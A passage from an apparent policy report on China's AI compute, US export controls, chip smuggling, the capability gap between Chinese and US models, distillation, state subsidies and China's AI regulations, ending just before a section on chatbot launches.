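Wang and many others cite the same figures as evidence of waste: more than 500 data centre projects proposed in 2023 and 2024, centres running at 20% to 30% of capacity, and more than 100 projects scrapped. These figures come from different sources and are not equally reliable.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the count of 500 projects to the firm KZ Consulting and dates them all to 2023. The news site Sixth Tone dates them to between late 2023 and early 2024. At least 150 projects were reportedly in operation by late 2024. Proposing a data centre costs little, so the 500 proposals are better evidence of enthusiasm than of waste.

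The estimate of 20% to 30% comes from four sources who spoke to Reuters. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relays a similar figure from MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Neither figure is a measurement, and the two may not be independent, since both could come from the same talk within the industry.

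The cancellations are better documented. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

Local governments wanted to build AI data centres because the property market had slumped and they needed another source of growth. After ChatGPT, AI looked like the obvious candidate. Developers of the centres expected the government and state-owned companies to be their customers. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that Jixi, a coal-mining city in the north-east, signed a deal for a 14 billion yuan data centre that would use only Chinese suppliers. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that government-built centres often have to use Chinese hardware and software, which work with only some models. Companies that wanted to run other models needed Nvidia chips, so they could not use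 these centres.

China can have idle data centres and a shortage of compute at the same time because much of the spare capacity is in small centres, far from customers or equipped with chips that few developers want. Counting that capacity would overstate how much compute China's leading developers could use.

The central government has responded by reviewing the sector nationwide. Wang reports that the NDRC has told local governments to avoid duplicating one another's investments and has tightened approval requirements for new projects. Customers may also have started using some of the idle capacity since these estimates appeared. By Wang's figures, companies and the public used AI models on China's public clouds nearly five times as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024.

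### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

Besides steering state-linked data centres towards Chinese chips, Beijing banned purchases of two Nvidia chips in 2025, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to IFP, a US think tank. Nvidia had weakened both so that it could sell them in China. The United States was by then willing to allow H20 sales, so Beijing's own ban contributed to the shortage that followed.

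Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and harder to program. By June 2025, RAND had found fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. An order to buy Chinese chips may hurt a frontier developer more than all the vouchers it could claim would help.

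### What the export controls cover

The United States first restricted chipmaking machines, with controls that date back to 2018, and sales to particular companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 it restricted all chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it widened the limits.

The limits on chipmaking machines are harder to overcome with money. A chip's power depends largely on how many transistors fit on each square millimetre. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit about half as many as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. To catch up, SMIC would need advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Western suppliers are not allowed to sell these to China. The Big Fund can pay for research into Chinese versions, but Epoch AI does not expect any until after 2030.

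Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. China makes very little of this memory. Huawei designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how these limits add up:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
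|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced or sold | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (Ascend 950, B300) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are much weaker, so its output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's compute, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of the H100, which is four years old. Nvidia's lead is narrower per dollar, at about 3.4 times, and the two companies may offer equal memory speed per dollar, but Epoch AI had to assume Huawei's price for these comparisons. Huawei probably does worse than the table suggests because its software is less mature.

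Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This takes more space and electricity for the same work, and the hubs in western China have both. But it also needs more chips, which are scarce. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

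Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, up to 2028. Most of that gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package, since its manufacturing process will improve only slightly. Nvidia is also enlarging its chips, and it uses a better process. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

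### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have three ways around the controls, and each has added a good deal of compute.

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign parts before export controls tightened. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

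Finished chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China. The researchers added up court cases and press reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, then allowed for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by what each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

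Each method depends heavily on guesses, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. The researchers' central assumption is that the public learns of about a quarter of smuggled chips, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Their 90% range for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

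Until recently, the simplest way for a Chinese company to use the best Nvidia chips, which it could not buy, was to rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover rented compute. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

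The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved to close this route in November 2026. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres already renting out more than this must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, when the rule took effect, or stop. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers chips that someone else uses to train models for Chinese companies. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless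 they are for US companies that report the shipments.

Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), although some press reports describe the rule as a ban. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, can be exempt. The rule's effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants and whether data centre owners tell the truth about their customers. Chinese developers that rely on rented chips could lose a large part of their compute by the middle of February 2027.

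### The H200 sales

The H200 is an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. It has about the same computing speed as the H100, which makes it much better than anything Huawei sells. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its rules the following month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to US customers. A US laboratory had to test the chips bound for China, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

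Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports. By November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, equal to roughly two-thirds of the compute that Huawei will produce all year. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending in late October.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also left these shipments out of its sales forecast. Kress gave no reason. Her announcement came a day after the US released its rule on rented compute, and a week after Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, left the company. US law still allows H200 exports with a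 licence, so Nvidia could resume them. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures against the new US rule.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 13%, mainly because they count different things:

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
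|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
| Epoch AI, customs records | About 10% | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips |
| ChinaTalk | About an eighth | All compute that China can use, including chips rented abroad |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Including smuggled chips would add roughly three percentage points, bringing it close to the customs estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), most of it from Chinese-made and rented chips. If the new US rule cuts off rented compute, China's share on this measure will fall towards the other two estimates.

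The customs estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent of the three and the only one with a matching figure for the United States, whose share is 72%, about seven times China's. A year earlier, Tao cited Epoch AI estimates of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% may partly reflect a change of method, but Epoch AI's count of chip owners also shows China's share falling over time.

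A country's total computing power does not show how much its best AI developers have. US companies also use theirs to run services for customers around the world, and China could support a frontier model with a smaller total if it concentrated its chips in a few places. So far it has spread them across many companies and cities, which RAND calls inefficient.

### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

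Supporters of the controls argue that the controls have worked and that China cannot soon make up for them with its own production. McGuire makes this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and opposes loosening the controls. RAND's researchers also conclude that limits on chipmaking machines have set back China's mass production of AI chips by years, and they report that ByteDance and Baidu have complained about a lack of compute. Some proposals for slowing AI development in the West rely on tightening the controls further.

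Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to work faster. Huang, whose company lost sales to the controls, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). RAND also thinks the controls will probably strengthen parts of China's chip industry. Xi Jinping called for "self-reliance" in AI hardware and software at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. Chinese developers have learned to get more out of each chip, for example by processing many users' requests together. China has also retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals that US manufacturers need.

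Allowing more chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026 did little to slow its drive for self-reliance. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 and held up the H200 at the border. Chinese leaders may now want their own chip industry whatever the United States does. Or they may have expected Washington to change its mind again, in which case the earlier controls are still the cause of the drive.

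The critics' argument also applies better to some controls than to others. Blocking Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei's output in 2026 depends on how much memory it can get, so it cannot make many more chips for them. In the short run, the limits on memory and machines don't send customers to Chinese suppliers, because none can yet fill the gap. Over a longer period, they encourage China to develop its own. Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors to make up for its older manufacturing process, and expects the first Ascend chip of this kind in 2030. If Epoch AI's projections are right, the controls will deprive China of a great deal of compute until then, and the benefits of self-reliance will mostly come later.

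## Has state support brought Chinese AI close to the frontier?

Chinese AI is close to the frontier, but the evidence that subsidies brought it there is weak. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best released US models by about six to nine months. State support has helped Chinese developers, but private companies did most of the development, and they learned a good deal from one another and from US models.

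### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI rates AI models on a single scale that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. On that scale, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, released that April. A newer Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

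The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
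| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches OpenAI's on well-known public tests in mathematics and science. It does much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results. It also reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that DeepSeek had reported, to check that it was running the model correctly.

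To turn such results into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability *θ*<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's final scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was close to GPT-5's, a model about eight months older.

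Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed to come closer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat those two at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", summarised in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reported a gap of "a matter of weeks".

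A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best US models turned about 20 of these flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to see their full ability, and they call the results preliminary. Chris McGuire, speaking in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, took the results to mean a gap of about six months in hacking skills.

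Estimates by politicians and policy experts vary just as much. CSIS, a Washington think tank, said in July that the gap was months rather than years. In September, President Trump claimed a lead of a year or more, which is longer than any of the 2026 measurements above. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said in October that the lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

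The gap has probably grown since the summer. The late-November Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the estimates differ

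Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages, which are easy to misread. Stanford's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7% ahead in March (reported in MeriTalk, 2026). This finding rests on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one (Rogelberg, 2026). The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so a 2.7% lead has no clear meaning. Arena users also tend to ask everyday questions that both models answer well, while differences show up more on hard tasks.

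Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on another benchmark, LiveBench, in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A small gap near the top of a scale can understate the difference in ability. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's model lost.

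Developers can also prepare their models for known benchmarks. Many buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which describes this as standard practice across the industry, not just in China. A model trained this way can do well on the benchmark but less well at similar office work. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* found that Kimi K3 disappointed in use and needed far more computation per task than US models. Still, Chinese models are good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove most of Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

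Timing also affects the gap, which is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows with each new US model. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place between July and mid-September, though its performance had not declined. Axios' headline and Fedasiuk's report both appeared near the low point.

Changes to the tests can make a gap look larger, too. In August, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 and both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November, after changing its method, it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be much worse than Kimi K3, so most of the fall from 60 to 47 presumably comes from the new method. The true gap probably widened by much less than the scores suggest.

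CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that the United States is ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady one. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to the seven-month average from Epoch AI, which is not a government body. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4.

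All these figures compare released models, but developers in both countries also have unreleased ones. Suppose a US developer tests a model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer for one. A public gap of seven months would then mean a ten-month gap inside the companies. If Chinese developers waited longer than US ones, the true gap would be smaller than the public one. Trump's claim of a year could be correct if unreleased models are counted, but outsiders cannot check it.

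### What Chinese companies did themselves

State investment came too late to explain DeepSeek's success. Its founder's hedge fund paid for R1, and DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, two months before the National AI Fund bought a small stake in the company. RAND judged in June 2025 that innovation at private technology companies had driven most of the growth of Chinese AI, and that state support had made the industry more competitive. RAND based this on its reading of the industry and did not calculate the state's share of the progress. The judgment also predates many of the state funds' largest AI investments.

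China has more serious AI developers than the United States, and in that respect its competition is fiercer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading US developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. If DeepSeek falters, as it did in 2025 when it attracted less attention, Moonshot or Z.ai may produce the next strong model. But each company has less money and fewer chips than it would in a more concentrated industry. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to the researcher Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House committee in April 2026.

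Skilled researchers are part of the reason Chinese companies do so much with less. Some well-known ones, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned from the United States, but this is unusual. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions six years later. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of US salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

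China's AI companies depend mainly on people who trained at home, often at public universities. Public university training is a form of state support, and RAND counts it as one. But China would have built up its universities without any AI plan, and the same universities have trained many of the people who now work for US developers. According to Zilan Qian's figures, researchers from China made up 35.7% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

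Zilan Qian doubts that China has a special advantage in data. Developers everywhere train mostly on the same internet text, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Chinese companies rarely exchange data from their own platforms, and they still have to buy much of the specialised data needed for later stages of training.

Chinese companies publish their models' weights and describe how they trained them, so rivals can build on each other's work. Moonshot, for example, based its Kimi K2 on a design similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which advises the US Congress, concludes in *Two Loops* that this openness helps Chinese developers improve their models faster. It also makes a chip shortage less damaging, because companies do not each have to spend compute discovering the same technique. The central government now encourages open release,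 but companies also have commercial reasons for it. Open release can help a little-known developer win users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China.

### How much did they take from US models?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the new model can learn the method as well as the result. Distillation saves the developer much of the cost of working out what good answers look like, but it still has to train a capable model first, on vast amounts of text and with its own compute.

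On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from advanced US models. They called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress is due to distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

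In July, the White House said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some AI experts doubt this, according to Semafor. Fable 5 came out in June, only a few weeks before Kimi K3 was released on 16 July. That would be enough time to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the beginning. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier in training.

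In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to the model's capabilities but doesn't come close to fully explaining them. He put Kimi K3 about six months behind the frontier, and at least four. In his view, it was closer in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, than in pre-training on raw text. Distillation would produce that pattern, since it mostly helps with post-training. It is also becoming more useful because post-training makes up a growing share of the work. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Zilan Qian, post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026.

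Kimi K3's poor results at hacking may be another sign of distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of US models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer training a model on their answers would get few good examples of hacking. But the results could also be poor because Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into programming.

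Better evidence may come soon, because copying has become harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and US developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. This has reportedly begun to affect DeepSeek. If Chinese models now fall further behind, distillation probably mattered a great deal. However, the United States restricted rented compute only a month later, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it has fewer chips, so the two causes will be hard to tell apart.

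### What economists have found about Chinese subsidies

Economists have studied China's subsidies for other industries in more detail than those for AI. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for favoured industries total about 4% of China's GDP a year. The paper also uses a model of the economy to estimate that industrial policy draws workers and capital into the wrong places, lowering overall productivity by about 1.2%.

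*Picking Winners?*, by Branstetter, Li and Ren, examines subsidies to individual Chinese companies listed on stock exchanges between 2007 and 2018. Less productive companies tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies meant for research or new equipment did no better. Subsidised companies did employ more people, which may be what many local officials wanted.

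China's support for shipbuilding expanded the industry but added much less to shipbuilders' profits than it cost the state. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur could not observe most of the support directly, so they inferred it from how shipyards around the world invested, produced and closed. They then simulated the industry without the support and estimated that China's policy from 2006 to 2013 raised investment in its shipyards by about 140% and its share of the world market by more than 40%. But for every 100 yuan the state spent, Chinese shipbuilders earned only about 18 yuan in extra profits over their lifetimes. Support for new shipyards was the most wasteful because it attracted inefficient companies. Support for production and investment worked better, especially at the more productive yards.

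The evidence most favourable to state support, and most directly about AI, comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues, who compared state and private funds that invest in Chinese AI companies. Their work is the basis of the Stanford brief on government venture capital. State funds spread their money over more places and chose companies that looked weaker at the start. Growth at those companies then sped up more than at privately backed ones, and private funds often followed the state's lead. State investors may therefore find good companies that private investors overlook. But weaker companies have more room to improve, and private investors may follow a state fund because they see its stake as a sign of political favour, whatever the quality of the business.

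These findings apply only partly to AI. The IMF's estimate covers the whole economy, so it cannot show whether AI got too much or too little support. It also measures lost output, which Chinese leaders may accept in return for chips that no foreign government can cut off. The study of listed companies ends in 2018, before today's model developers existed. Beraja and colleagues cover AI, but most of the companies in their data make products such as face recognition and factory software.

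A subsidised shipyard can win market share by selling ordinary ships cheaply. An AI developer can win users the same way, but a lower price does not make its model more capable, which is what reaching the frontier requires. The shipbuilding study is therefore a better guide to how widely people will use Chinese AI than to how good it will be. Its finding about new companies still applies to AI, because local governments have again paid many similar companies to enter the same business.

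### The Hundred Model War

By the middle of 2023, China had at least 130 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or about 40% of the world's total. The rush to build them began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and became known as the Hundred Model War. According to Wang, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and dozens of smaller companies released nearly identical models. By October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence counted more than 1,100 models.

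Much of this effort was wasted. Many of the new developers have since raised money at lower valuations, changed their business or closed. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or given up their registration in the past two years, but that figure includes any small company that registered itself as an AI business, so it is weak evidence about model developers.

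The same contest led Chinese developers to cut the price of using their models by more than 90%, partly by finding ways to answer more requests with each chip. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because better hardware and software lowered costs everywhere. Low prices attracted customers in China and abroad. In February 2026 Chinese models handled more text than US models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. A month later they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Both sites attract users who like cheap or open models, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is probably smaller.

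China can gain from its AI developers even if most of them are bad investments, because different people bear the costs and get the benefits. When a developer fails, its investors, often including the local government, lose their money. Its engineers take what they learned to stronger companies, and its customers switch to a rival that has had to cut prices to survive. The survivors may still struggle, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030.

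Electric vehicles followed a similar course. Subsidies and tax breaks helped about 500 ventures start between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them closed after 2020 as the state withdrew its support and competition grew. Price wars left the remaining carmakers with costs low enough to compete abroad. In 2025 BYD, which was already making electric cars before the boom, sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees AI going the same way, with an overcrowded home market pushing the best companies to look for customers abroad.

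The comparison with carmakers does not hold for frontier models, because advanced AI chips are scarce in China. When a failed carmaker uses up steel and batteries, its rivals can easily buy more. But if a developer that later fails spends six months training a model on 2,000 Nvidia chips, DeepSeek or Moonshot cannot use those chips in the meantime. The Hundred Model War may therefore have slowed the developers closest to the frontier while spreading AI faster through the Chinese economy.

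### Did subsidies make the difference?

The race argument's premise that state support keeps Chinese developers close to the frontier is half right. They are close, if a gap of several months counts as close. They have stayed within 14 months of the United States since 2023, and although the gap has grown recently, the next Chinese release may reverse some of that growth.

There is much less evidence that state support is the reason. DeepSeek reached the front without state investors, and compute vouchers are too small to pay for frontier models. Few leading models were trained on the chips that state funds helped develop. Some state actions also held developers back, such as the ban on buying certain Nvidia chips and the restrictions on US investors. But the state also paid for universities and power lines, and its money kept some companies going when private investors left. Moonshot, in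 which government bodies indirectly own a sizeable stake, may have needed state support more than DeepSeek did. None of the economic studies estimates how many months behind China would be without this help, so a moderate effect remains possible.

If the state's help made little difference, the United States could not widen its lead much by getting China to cut its subsidies. Limits on chips and distillation would probably do more. These limits could also make Chinese state support more important. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers lose access to rented Nvidia chips, their progress will depend much more on a chip industry that the state has been building for over a decade.

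## What rules does China place on its own AI developers?

China has more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI. A company that trains its own chatbot must test it and get the regulator's approval before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules mostly concern political content, social stability and harm to consumers. The risks at the centre of the Western debate, such as AI that helps people make weapons or escapes human control, appear mainly in non-binding guidance.

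### The rules in order

| Date | Rule | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media | Label realistic fake images, voices and video; check users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Screen training data, test the model and file with the regulator before launch |
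| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Mark AI output both visibly and inside the file |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Face higher fines for security failures; the law also gains its first clause on AI |
| March 2026 | Ethics review | Review the ethics of AI projects |
| July 2026 | Human-like companions | Assess safety before launch; respond when users are at risk |

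Most of these dates come from Mint and the US law firm Latham & Watkins. The date for the ethics rule is when regulators issued it, and the other dates are when the rules took effect.

The 2022 rule covers the software that decides which videos, posts and products each user sees. A national campaign against misuse of such algorithms began in late 2024. It targeted platforms that showed users ever more of the same material, rigged lists of trending topics, charged regular customers higher prices or harmed gig workers, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025.

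China's rule on synthetic media requires services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get the consent of anyone they imitate.

The 2023 rule on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) has affected developers most. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the rule's main goal was to stop publicly available models from producing content that breaks China's censorship rules. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only internally or is still developing.

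Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated material with both a visible notice, such as "content generated by AI", and hidden information in the file that software can read. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have worked on recognising one another's hidden labels.

China's legislature passed only one item in the table, the Cybersecurity Law, and ministries and agencies issued the rest. The law's new clause on AI supports the technology's development and calls for ethical standards and risk monitoring, but it sets no specific tests for developers.

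The ethics review measures could reach further into research. Under a draft from August 2025, reviewers would assess bias, robustness and record-keeping, and experts would further check listed kinds of research, including highly autonomous decision-making systems and systems that steer public opinion. If the final measures kept that list, a developer may have to satisfy experts about some projects long before it has a product to launch.

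The rules on companions cover chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, called the draft rules a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from censorship towards wider harms to society. According to Picozza (2026), in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, the draft required chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours, and children needed a guardian's consent to use one for emotional companionship. It also required providers to watch for signs of addiction or extreme distress and step in.

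The final version took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, and may differ from the draft on these points. It does require providers to identify risks to users promptly, respond to them, and give users an easy way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

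China still has no general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said only that the government was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, reuse tools from earlier rules and leave many details to technical standards, which companies help to write.

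### How a company launches a chatbot

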